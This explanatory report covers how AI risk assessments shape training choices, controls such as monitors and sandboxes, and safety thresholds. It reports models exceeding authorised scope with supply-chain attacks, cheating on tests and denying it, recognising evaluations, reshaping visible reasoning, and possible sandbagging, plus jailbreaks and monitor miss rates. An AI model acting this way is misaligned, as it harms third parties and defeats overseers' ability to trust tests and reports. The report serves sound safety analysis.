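# How AI risk assessment shapes model development and controls

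## What risk assessment, development practices and controls are

AI risk assessment means estimating how severe and how likely the harms from an AI system are. Companies that build AI models use the results to choose development practices and controls. Development practices are choices about data, training or design that change the model itself. Controls are measures around the model that detect or limit harm, such as monitoring, filtering and access limits. Much of this vocabulary comes from older branches of safety engineering, and most of it applies reasonably well to AI.

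### Risk as severity and likelihood

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific assessment written for policymakers, defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. The definition covers harms from developing AI as well as from deploying or using it. Including development matters because a model can do damage before anyone outside the company has used it. A hazard is an event or activity with the potential to cause harm, such as letting a model write and run code. The risk from that hazard depends on who can use the model, which machines the code can reach and how often things go wrong.

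The simplest way to combine probability and severity is to multiply them. If a system can cause several harms, each with a probability *p* and a severity *s*, the expected harm is the sum of *p* × *s* over all of them. A one-in-a-hundred chance of losing $1 million and a one-in-a-million chance of losing $10 billion both have an expected loss of $10,000. Few people would treat those two risks alike, which is a good reason to report probability and severity separately rather than only their product.

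Separating likelihood from severity also helps with choosing a response, because different measures reduce each one. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy AI agents (systems that pursue goals and take actions with little human oversight), distinguishes prevention controls, which make failures rarer, from recovery controls, which limit the damage. If an agent misreads one instruction in two hundred, the firm running it may accept the errors when the agent drafts meeting notes, but will want a cap on each payment and a way to recover money when it pays invoices. Because the same flaw can need very different controls depending on the agent's task, the framework lists options for each type of failure and leaves the choice to the deploying organisation.

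### The life of a model

Developers can apply different measures at different stages of a model's life. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes these stages in order but notes that in practice they overlap and repeat.

Developers first collect text, images and other material from across the internet, remove duplicates and filter out some of the harmful content. During pre-training, they feed the model billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, to reduce its mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but isn't specialised for a particular task.

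Post-training adapts the base model for use. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains it further on chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, the developer scores the model's outputs and rewards the good ones. The scores come from human judgements or, for maths and code, from an automatic check. Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specifications, so a good deal of assessment happens during training.

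At this point the developer has a model but not yet a product. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other parts. A system may also include a filter that blocks harmful inputs or outputs, and scaffolding, which is software that lets a model plan and use tools.

Deployment means putting the system to real use. In internal deployment, the users are the developer's own staff and systems, often before any public release. In external deployment, they are customers or the public, who reach the system through an app or a programming interface. Some developers also publish the model's weights for anyone to download, which makes the model "open-weight". After release, developers monitor the system and update it, often with more fine-tuning, so the model in use may differ from the one the developer assessed.

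Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, so a developer who discovers a problem after pre-training has a strong reason to avoid starting again and will look to post-training and controls first. Timing also limits how useful a finding is. Since January 2025, capability gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, and a test of the base model can miss these gains.

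### Three areas of safety work, then four

The division of safety work into risk assessment, development and control comes from the *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a research agenda that grew out of an April 2025 conference in Singapore. More than 100 people from 11 countries took part, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In this scheme, development covers specifying the behaviour a developer wants, designing a system to behave that way and verifying that it does. Control covers monitoring the system and intervening to correct it, often in a repeating feedback loop.

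Risk assessment informs both what the contributors call "safer development practices" and "control practices". Developers also use it to determine whether a risk has crossed a threshold, a level fixed in advance at which some action is required. Consequential decisions already rest on these measurements, although the contributors wrote that current approaches are immature and generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision.

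In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, officials from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority described the agenda as a living document. In 2025 societal resilience was a subheading under control. When researchers met again in Singapore in May 2026, they made it a fourth area, reasoning that growing misuse and malfunction had shown the gaps in prevention. Resilience means preparing society to withstand harm and recover from it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives examples such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and keeping offline backups that an organisation can restore after a cyberattack. These measures don't change the model or the system built on it, and many are outside the developer's control. There is little concrete evidence so far on how well they work against AI-related harms.

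The 2026 safety report has its own four-part scheme, which *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) summarises as training interventions, deployment interventions, post-deployment monitoring and societal resilience. Both schemes are ordered by time, with development before deployment and control after it. This order is convenient for organising a research agenda but works less well for sorting individual measures.

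### Does the measure change the model or its surroundings?

It is more reliable to distinguish development practices from controls by what they change than by date. A development practice changes the model's weights, so its effect remains if the weights are copied onto another company's computers, while a control is not copied with them.

When a user asks a chatbot how to grow a dangerous pathogen and gets no useful answer, the developer may have trained the model to decline, or a separate filter may have blocked the answer the model wrote. The user may be unable to tell which. Only the trained refusal is in the model's weights, so if the developer publishes them, anyone who runs a downloaded copy can leave out the filter. They can also try to train the refusal away, but that takes some work. The filter is often a trained model too, but training it doesn't change the chatbot's weights.

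The *Singapore Consensus* uses the example of a similar filter, which blocks questions about bioweapons, to show that its own areas overlap. The filter is a control if the system is just the language model, but adding it is part of designing the system if the system includes the filter. (The area numbers in the caption don't quite fit this reading, apparently by mistake.) The ambiguity is real, but it goes away if the question is about the model instead of the system. As a result, a lot of ordinary product engineering counts as control. For instance, a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of every conversation, affects what the model writes but is still a control because the weights are the same with or without it.

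A sandbox used during training is a control, though it is harder to classify. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that limits what an agent can reach. During reinforcement learning, for example, a developer might let an agent practise software tasks in a sandbox with no route to the open internet. The isolation contains the agent's actions while it learns, and would do so even if the agent learned nothing. The timing does suggest a development practice, and the researchers who revised the Singapore scheme in 2026 discussed sandboxing as part of development.

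But the sandbox is also where the agent earns its rewards, and an agent can't learn from actions it never gets to take. If the developer chooses the tasks, tools and scoring inside the sandbox to teach the agent something, those choices are development practices. The same software can therefore include both controls and development practices, so it makes sense to classify the restrictions that contain the agent separately from the choices meant to teach it.

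Monitoring a model's internal use is a control, even before any customer has seen the model, because it changes only the model's surroundings, not the model itself. For example, a developer's engineers give a new model real work on the company's own code, and a monitoring program logs its actions and alerts a person when something looks wrong. If the developer later trains the model on the transcripts that triggered alerts, that training is a development practice, and it also affects how much people can trust the monitor afterwards.

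### Controls begin before release

It follows that a developer can apply controls at every stage of a model's life. The table gives typical examples.

| Stage | Development practice | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection and pre-training | Filtering dangerous material out of the data | Limits on who can reach the partly trained weights |
| Post-training | Rewarding the model for declining harmful requests | Isolation of training environments; logs of what agents do there |
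| Internal deployment | Fine-tuning on faults that staff report | Monitoring of internal use; narrow permissions for agents |
| External deployment | Further fine-tuning after release | Input and output filters; checks on customers; withdrawal of access |

Monitoring a model used inside the company can arguably count as monitoring "after deployment". The 2025 safety report defines deployment as implementing AI systems in real-world applications, products or services, which could include an agent working on a company's live code. But monitoring in the training sandbox still happens before deployment. People also usually take "after deployment" to mean "after release", so a developer may put off building controls until launch day.

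The period before release is also the one that outsiders see least. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the public and policymakers know little about how developers build, safeguard and evaluate their most advanced models, especially systems used only inside AI companies. A scheme that applies only from release leaves out the period when nobody outside the developer can notice a missing control.

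A company that builds a customer-service chatbot on another firm's closed model usually has little or no say over the weights, so nearly everything it can do about a risk is a control. The original developer can both change the weights and add controls, which is one reason findings are most useful to the developer, and most useful early.

### The older engineering model

The practice of assessing risks before acting on them long predates AI safety. ISO 31000, the general risk-management standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), separates risk assessment from risk treatment. Assessors identify risks, analyse them and evaluate which ones need treatment. Treatment can mean dropping the activity, removing the source of the risk, making the harm less likely or less severe, sharing the risk (through insurance, for example) or knowingly accepting it. The risk that remains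 after treatment is called residual risk, and if it is still too high, the organisation treats it again. Withholding a model, filtering its outputs and releasing it unchanged would all count as treatments, and the standard does not rank them.

Machine safety does have a ranking of controls. ISO 12100 (ISO, 2010) sets out how designers should find a machine's hazards over its whole life cycle and then eliminate them or reduce the risk. Fabrico's *Machinery Risk Assessment*, a vendor's guide to the standard, gives the required order: inherently safe design, then safeguarding, then information for use. For a press that can crush a hand, the designer first tries to make the gap too small for a hand to enter. If the press can't work that way, the designer fits a guard that stops it whenever someone opens the guard. A warning label comes last. Design comes first because workers take guards off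 and ignore labels, but they can't put a hand into a gap that is too small for it. ISO is revising the standard, and the draft keeps a three-step method.

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is probably the closest AI equivalent of designing the hazard out. An output filter serves as a guard, and a model card, a developer's document describing a model's capabilities and limits, serves as information for use.

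Trained refusal is harder to place in the machine-safety order. It is part of the model, so it looks like design, but it is more like a guard in that the dangerous capability may still be there behind it. The *Singapore Consensus* mentions a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions to people who asked in Morse code, a flaw discovered only after release. It also reports that a few dozen steps of further training on harmful data can often undo the best available protections against tampering with a model's weights. An engineer can look at the press and see that the gap has gone, but according to the *Singapore Consensus*, no test available in 2025 could rule out a given harmful capability in a model. An AI developer who tries to design out a hazard therefore has much weaker grounds for skipping guards.

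## Kinds of assessment finding and what each can decide

A finding is one result of an assessment, stated with the conditions under which the assessors obtained it. It can concern what a model can do (capability), how often it does something when it has the opportunity (propensity), how well the measures against harm work (safeguard effectiveness), or who can use the system and with which tools and permissions (exposure). A developer needs all four, because a model may never use a dangerous skill, and a less capable model may still do real damage if it has access to a payments system. Confusing them leads to the wrong remedy, such as retraining a model when the problem is an account check that lets anyone through.

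### What a model can do

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that two OpenAI models had completed its hardest cyberattack test, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company with sensitive research. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*, the test took five months to build, and GPT-6.2 Astra completed it in just over five hours without human help. The simulated network had no human defenders, and AISI ran the models without the safeguards that usually stop them from helping with attacks.

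A capability finding like this can justify training the model to refuse requests for attacks, or filtering attack material out of its successor's training data. It can also justify controls such as guarding the weights more closely and limiting the model's cyber skills to customers the developer has vetted. It doesn't show whether the model would attack anything on its own initiative, whether a user could talk it out of a refusal, or whether the attack would work on a network that people are monitoring.

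A finding of low capability can decide more than a finding of high capability. If a model really can't plan an attack, its propensity to attack and the quality of its filters hardly matter. But the developer has to be confident that the assessors tried hard enough to get the model to do it, and that is difficult to establish.

### What it tends to do

AISI has also measured how often models go beyond their instructions. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* describes simulated cyber tasks in which a model could stay within its authorised scope or attack third parties. GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack (slipping malicious code into software that others rely on) in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Astra's written reasoning often showed that it had recognised the limits of the task before exceeding them. The behaviour became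 much less common when the researchers stated that anything not specifically listed was out of scope.

The 29.2% therefore applies to Astra under one set of instructions, and a developer shouldn't quote it without them. A propensity finding can justify a change to training, such as penalising out-of-scope actions or removing tasks that reward them. It can also justify controls, such as better-worded instructions, narrower permissions or a monitor. It doesn't show how much harm the behaviour would do. A low propensity also doesn't protect against malicious users, because a model that never attacks on its own initiative may still attack on request.

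A model's propensities can also distort a capability finding. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) describes cyber tests in which AISI caught each of five leading models cheating. Few admitted it when questioned. A score that counts a task as solved when the model cheated may overstate its skill, so assessors have to check how the model reached the answer.

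### Whether the safeguards hold

Assessors measure how well a safeguard works by attacking it. They might count how many harmful requests get through a filter, or time how long skilled people need to find a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past refusals and filters. Anthropic argued in November 2026 that refusal rates and single-prompt tests can miss how a model behaves in real situations. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* gives the example of a model that responds properly at first, then provides harmful information after the user gradually changes the context. Repetition also helps an attacker. If a filter lets through 1% of harmful requests and each try is independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one success.

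A poor result in a safeguard test can lead the developer to train the model further. OpenAI adjusted the refusal boundaries of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol after their resistance to jailbreaks fell, according to the system card (OpenAI's safety document for the release) quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The developer can also use safeguard findings to decide whether to replace a filter, add a second one behind it, or trust the existing one enough to widen access. Even a good result applies only to the attacks the assessors tried and the version they tested. It also doesn't show how much the safeguard is needed, since a weak filter matters little if the model is harmless without it.

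### Who can use it, and with what

Assessors establish exposure mostly by counting accounts, tools, permissions, runs per day and the systems an agent can reach. They count these because, as AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains, the more access an agent has and the higher the stakes of its task, the more harm it could do if it acts incorrectly or exceeds its instructions.

A developer can usually change exposure faster than it can change a model's behaviour, so exposure findings mostly lead to controls, such as removing a permission, capping the number of runs or keeping an agent off live systems. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* groups measures by the stage of use, which is roughly a grouping by exposure. It lists sandboxes for research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal deployment, and protection against misuse and misalignment at scale for external deployment.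 (Alignment means that a model behaves as its developer intends.)

Exposure findings help a developer choose which situations to train a model for, but they don't show whether anything will go wrong in those situations. They can also go out of date even if the model doesn't change, for instance when a customer connects an agent to its payroll system.

### One cyber score, four decisions

In an invented case, a model solves 45 of 50 tasks in a test of network attacks, and its developer wants to offer it as a coding agent that will do 10,000 runs a day. Assessors measure the agent's propensity to attack machines outside its task, which could be 1 run in 1,000 or 1 run in 5. They also test the monitor that should stop such attacks, which misses 1 attack in 100 if it is strong and half of them if it is weak. Multiplying the number of daily runs by the propensity and the monitor's miss rate gives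 the number of attacks that get through each day.

| Propensity | Monitor | Attacks that get through each day | Reasonable decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (1 in 1,000) | Strong (misses 1 in 100) | 0.1 | Release the agent with the monitor on |
| Low (1 in 1,000) | Weak (misses 1 in 2) | 5 | Improve the monitor before release; until then, give staff a version with no route to outside machines |
| High (1 in 5) | Strong (misses 1 in 100) | 20 | Retrain before release; until then, have a person approve every network action |
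| High (1 in 5) | Weak (misses 1 in 2) | 1,000 | Keep the agent in a sandbox, retrain it and rebuild the monitor |

The capability score is the same in every row, so it can't determine which row applies. It does give the developer a reason to take even five attacks a day seriously, because a model this skilled could do a lot of damage with each one. In the two middle rows, the unruly agent with the strong monitor makes four times as many unauthorised attacks as the well-behaved agent with the weak monitor, but a developer who looked only at the monitor's results would rank them the other way round. The number of attacks also depends on exposure. At 100 runs a day instead of 10,000, the third row falls to one attack every five days.

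This calculation assumes that the monitor misses the same share of attacks from both versions of the agent. That could be wrong if, for example, the training that lowered the propensity mostly removed obvious attacks and left well-hidden ones. The calculation also leaves out attacks that people ask for, which low propensity does not prevent, so the developer in the first row still needs a separate finding on the filter that screens requests.

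### Why tests usually give a lower bound

Assessors want to know the worst a model could do across every prompt, tool and amount of effort. They can try only some of these, so the worst result they find is a lower bound on the worst possible. More time, better tools or a cleverer prompt may raise a score, but a failed attempt doesn't cancel an earlier success. AISI described its Zero Energy result as "a floor, not a ceiling" and thought the models' capabilities probably exceeded what it had reported.

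The bound applies to capability, not to real-world harm, because an attack that succeeds in a simulation without human defenders may fail against a real company. It also doesn't apply to how often a model misbehaves on average, since a test can overstate that rate as well as understate it.

Refusals are one reason capability scores come out too low. A model that refuses every task scores zero whether or not it could have done them. A developer can instead test a version of the model without refusal training. Its capabilities are closer to what an attacker would have after a successful jailbreak, or after stealing the weights and training the refusals away, so the result is a better basis for deciding how strong the safeguards must be. The score is still only a lower bound, and the released model's behavior needs a separate test. Switching off the filters is a different test, because it removes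 a control but leaves the trained refusals in the weights.

A propensity test in which a behaviour never appears limits how often the behaviour could occur, but doesn't rule it out. If it appears in none of *n* independent runs, the highest true rate *p* compatible with that result at 95% confidence satisfies (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* is roughly 3/*n*. After 300 clean runs, the true rate could still be 1%, which would mean 10,000 failures a day in a service with a million daily runs. This also assumes that the test runs resemble real use. The same limits apply to GPT-5.5's result of no completed supply-chain attacks in a smaller set of AISI's simulations.

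"We cannot rule it out" is a finding in its own right. It means that assessors looked for a danger, but their tests couldn't reliably separate a safe model from a dangerous one. This can happen because a study is too small or a test is too easy. The models AISI tested solved Zero Energy the first time the institute used it, so assessors can't tell from that test how much harder a network the models could break into.

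A developer can reasonably respond to the finding by running a harder test or switching on safeguards as a precaution. But the finding doesn't identify a behaviour to train away or justify announcing that the model is dangerous. Writers of executive summaries can easily shorten the finding to "no evidence of danger", which most readers will take as reassurance.

### A trial that both sides can cite

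*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public randomised trial of whether large language models help novices with risky laboratory work. The tasks modelled reverse genetics, the procedure for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received no protocol and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

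The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without language models. The other 77 could also use leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The preregistered primary measure was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

Four people in the language-model group (5.2%) managed this, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, but the trial had little power to detect a difference because so few people finished. If ten people in the language-model group had finished, twice as many as in the internet group, the difference would still not have been significant at the usual 5% level.

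Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five laboratory tasks in a post-hoc analysis. They estimated that access to the AI models multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42. Given the data and the assumptions of the statistical model, the true effect very probably lies between about a quarter fewer successes and about 2.6 times as many (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62).

A developer who is unconcerned about the risk can cite the primary result that, with the classifiers off, language models did not help more novices to finish. The interval also makes an effect larger than 2.62-fold unlikely. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the cloning task. People who used the models found them less helpful by the end than in week two.

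A cautious developer can cite the 1.42 and the upper end of the interval. The language-model group had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. For a harm as severe as a pandemic, even a modest increase in the number of people who can do the work would be worth preventing.

Both developers would be quoting the trial accurately. The relaxed one would overstate the result if he claimed that the models gave no help, and the cautious one would overstate it if she presented 1.42 as an established effect, because the interval includes no effect. The most defensible reading is that mid-2025 models didn't transform what novices could do in eight weeks, though they may have helped somewhat. The trial is also good evidence that high scores on biology benchmarks don't translate directly into success in the laboratory.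 It can't show that the more capable models of late 2026 are safe, and it didn't test what trained biologists could do with any of these models.

### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is a bigger problem for propensity findings than for any other kind. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, a low rate of misbehaviour in the test won't carry over to real use.

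Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, ran into this problem with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Apollo declined to issue an alignment assessment. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), the model so often said it was being tested that Apollo considered its own evaluations unreliable. In effect, this was a "cannot rule it out" finding about propensity, and it gave Anthropic no outside evidence that the model was either misaligned or safe. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes evaluation awareness as the blind spot of any behavioural test.

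Some experiments suggest that awareness of being tested makes models look better than they are. In a talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Apollo researcher Hobbhahn (2025) described results in which removing this awareness increased covert misbehaviour and inserting it had the opposite effect. He also cited Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers suppressed internal features they associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned being in a test less often and misbehaved more.

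By contrast, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work on open-weight reasoning models in which adding or removing stated awareness of being evaluated had little or no effect on the answers. It also cites experiments in which the size and direction of the effect varied between models.

By contrast, the newest evidence from OpenAI shows models behaving worse in a safety test than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares six models' behaviour in agent safety tests with their behaviour in comparable real situations. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports the results for one test, which measured whether agents respect warnings. The researchers compared behaviour in the test with anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's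 coding tool. All six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. They mentioned being in an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

When Hsu and Arnesen told agents only that they were in an evaluation, performance didn't change significantly, so awareness alone probably didn't make the models behave worse. Giving the agents a correct or incorrect account of the evaluation's purpose changed performance substantially, in opposite directions. In the original test, attempts that correctly guessed the purpose succeeded 61.3% of the time, compared with 22.8% for attempts that took it for a test of resistance to prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads). The lower rate makes sense because an agent that mistakes a genuine warning for a planted trick has a reason to ignore it.

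The test cases only approximately matched the real ones, and six models is a small sample. Still, the study is good evidence that awareness doesn't always make a model look better. OpenAI acknowledges in *How we measure alignment* (2026) that awareness can make a test either overstate or understate misbehaviour. A developer therefore can't correct for it by adding a fixed amount to every measured rate.

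OpenAI's models get better at detecting tests with each generation, as Infobae reports, so a new model may recognize a test setting that seemed realistic to an earlier one. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of test awareness than GPT-6 Astra, according to the system card that thezvi quotes. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no measured test awareness to nearly the level of US models within a few months.

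These measurements may be too low, because much of the evidence comes from a model's visible reasoning, and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it there. Visible reasoning is also becoming less dependable as evidence. Financial Express reports that in OpenAI's tests of whether a model can alter its visible reasoning on instruction, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 60.9% of cases for reasoning of moderate length, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

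AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws on its own pre-release tests and concludes that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some are weakening faster than they had anticipated. Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 risk report, described in Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, that models may recognise tests more often than researchers believe. The company warns that a model could deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous capabilities (sandbagging). The model's true capability could then be far above the measured lower bound.

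More realistic tests help to some extent. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* proposes taking real conversations with a recent model, removing identifying details, and using them to simulate a new model's deployment. The simulation can still look artificial if the simulated tools return inconsistent answers. Assessors can also measure how recognisable their tests are, for example with the benchmark in *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), and report the measurement alongside the test result.

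If a model probably recognised that it was being tested, any bad behaviour still deserves investigation, but good behaviour is weak grounds for removing a monitor or widening an agent's permissions. Meanwhile, the developer can limit exposure by running the agent in a sandbox. If the sandbox has no route to the payroll system and its isolation holds, the agent can't alter the payroll, whether or not it treats the situation as a test.

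## Thresholds that turn a finding into a required action

A developer who learns that a model can break into a company's network still has to decide what to do about it, often with a launch date approaching and rivals close behind. An if-then rule settles part of that decision in advance. The developer sets a threshold, writes down the action it requires, and then tests whether the model has reached that threshold. Several AI companies publish such rules. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists features the policies share, such as conditions for halting development, a timetable for tests and a procedure for updating the policy.

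### The rule in its formal version

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) starts from a risk tolerance, the most risk a developer may accept, preferably expressed as a probability and a severity over a given period. A key risk indicator is a measurable proxy for the risk, such as a score on a set of hacking tasks. A key control indicator is a proxy for how well safeguards are working, such as a model's resistance to jailbreaks. When the risk indicator reaches a set threshold, the control indicator must reach a matching one. If the developer can't achieve that, it must pause development until it can.

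Let *R*(*k*, *c*) be the residual risk, which rises with the risk indicator *k* and falls with the control indicator *c*. For a tolerance *T*, the rule requires *R*(*k*, *c*) ≤ *T*, so each value of *k* has a smallest acceptable value of *c*. Fixing any two of *k*, *c* and *T* determines the third.

In the paper's fictional example, a model scores 60% on Cybench, a benchmark of hacking tasks. The developer must then protect the weights to security level 3, a grade on an existing scale, to keep the yearly chance of an attack costing more than $500 million below 1%. (The paper has "below $500M", presumably a slip.)

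Campos and colleagues don't show the arithmetic behind this pairing, but a simple example illustrates it. Suppose the only danger is that someone steals the weights, and a model that scores 60% would give the thieves a 20% chance of doing that much damage. The yearly chance of theft must then stay below 5%, because 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01. If a later model scores 80% and raises the thieves' chance to 50%, the developer must keep the chance of theft below 2%. If its security team can only get that chance down to 5%, the developer can't build the later model without exceeding its tolerance. Campos and colleagues think developers are often in this position, because few measures exist against the gravest risks and capability is the main thing a developer can adjust.

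The 20% is the least certain number in this calculation, because nobody has observed enough thefts of model weights to estimate it reliably. Campos and colleagues suggest asking experts, for example, which task a model would have to complete to raise a criminal gang's odds of getting malware into an S&P 500 company by ten percentage points. They acknowledge that such links between capability and risk are still hard to establish.

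They also think regulators should set the tolerance, as aviation regulators do. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires catastrophic failures to occur less than once per billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flying by one plane. In early 2025 no AI developer had stated a tolerance like this. A company without one still accepts some level of risk whenever it chooses safeguards, but outsiders can't tell what that level is.

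### What current rules require, and at which stage

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers risks of severe harm in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. For weapons and cybersecurity, a model reaches High when it significantly increases an existing danger, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. It reaches Critical when it creates a new kind of danger, for example by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a High model and during the development of a Critical model, even if it doesn't plan to release it.

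Some duties at High start before deployment. The developer must secure the weights while building the model, and a model with High cyber capability needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. The 2025 text contains no safeguard standard for Critical, but OpenAI committed to halting further development until it had specified one.

OpenAI sets "indicative" scores for its automated tests, but a score alone doesn't trigger a required action. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold or that it hasn't, or recommend a deeper study. The group then sends a recommendation to OpenAI's leaders, who can reject it.

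*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting this framework after GPT-6 Astra came close to Critical in cybersecurity. No finished version appears to have come out by early December. OpenAI has also described separate safety reviews that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal deployment, and again before external deployment. Reviews at fixed stages can catch problems that no threshold covers.

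Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect in July. It has four thresholds: help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, help with new kinds, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. The threshold for misaligned AI depends partly on how heavily people rely on a system and which sensitive assets it can reach. A company could therefore cross it by giving an existing model more access to such assets, without changing the model's capabilities.

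For each threshold, Anthropic lists measures it plans to take whatever its rivals do, along with more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to meet alone. For the threshold on new kinds of weapons, it plans to extend its existing protections to more uses and to advise policymakers on early detection. It recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing their models.

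The policy also requires regular risk reports. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3, it said it would publish these every three to six months. They cover capabilities, routes to harm and safeguards together, and explain whether the company thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. The misalignment assessment in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is built on eight claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Critics can challenge such a claim directly, which makes the reasoning easier to check than a score alone. But a long argument has no obvious point at which an action becomes compulsory, and a company can keep adjusting its overall judgement.

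Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is closer to OpenAI's in form. It defines "critical capability levels" and uses early-warning tests to detect when a model is approaching one.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires a developer to determine whether the risk from a model is acceptable. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* publicly summarizes how the company meets this code, and also serves as the framework that a California law requires. It covers harms of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, a much lower threshold than in the *Preparedness Framework*. For most risk areas, OpenAI places a model in a capability tier, takes account of its safeguards, adds a safety margin and decides whether the residual risk is acceptable. If the risk is unacceptable, OpenAI doesn't deploy the model without further measures. If the risk is acceptable,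 OpenAI records its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they would no longer hold.

The acceptability test comes closer to measuring risk than a capability threshold does, because it takes safeguards into account. It also leaves more to judgement. OpenAI gives no maximum probability for the harms it lists, so its framework lacks the numerical tolerance that Campos and colleagues call for.

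### How early the trigger must come

A developer tests a model at intervals, and the model's abilities can grow between tests. The threshold for action therefore has to be below the dangerous level by a safety margin.

Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can complete hacking tasks that take an expert 40 hours. The length of task it can manage doubles every four months, which is also how often the developer tests it. A trigger at 40 hours would come too late, because a model that measures 39 hours today would pass and could reach 78 hours before the next test. The trigger has to be at 20 hours, half the dangerous level, so that a model that just passes will still be just under 40 hours at the next test, and the developer will catch it in time.

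In general, the highest safe trigger is *D* × 2<sup>−(*t* + *s*)/*d*</sup>, where *D* is the dangerous level, *d* is the doubling time, *t* is the time between tests and *s* is the time needed to put safeguards in place after an alarm. The table uses a doubling time of four months throughout.

| Months between tests | Months to put safeguards in place | Highest safe trigger, as a share of the dangerous level |
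|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 50% |
| 4 | 2 | 35% |
| 4 | 4 | 25% |
| 1 | 2 | 59% |
| 1 | 0 | 84% |

A developer who tests monthly and has safeguards ready can let a model get much closer to being dangerous before acting, so even a company in a hurry has a reason to test often and prepare early. OpenAI's 2025 framework includes some early preparation, with work on safeguards starting when a model appears likely to cross a threshold. Campos and colleagues suggest predicting when a model will cross one by using scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computing power used in training. They also recommend testing at set time intervals as well as after set increases in computing power, because better tools and prompts can make a model more capable without another large training run.

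The margin is only as reliable as the estimates used to set it. If the true doubling time is three months, a model that just passes at 20 hours will reach about 50 hours by the next test. If the test brings out only two-thirds of the model's real ability, the trigger has to drop from 20 hours to about 13. Test results are usually lower bounds on ability, so a developer should expect to lower the trigger somewhat.

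Halving also makes sense only for a quantity that can keep doubling, such as task length. A percentage score can't go above 100, and a model that scores 30% on Cybench isn't necessarily one doubling time behind a model that scores 60%. For a benchmark like that, the developer would have to look at how quickly earlier models moved from one score to the next.

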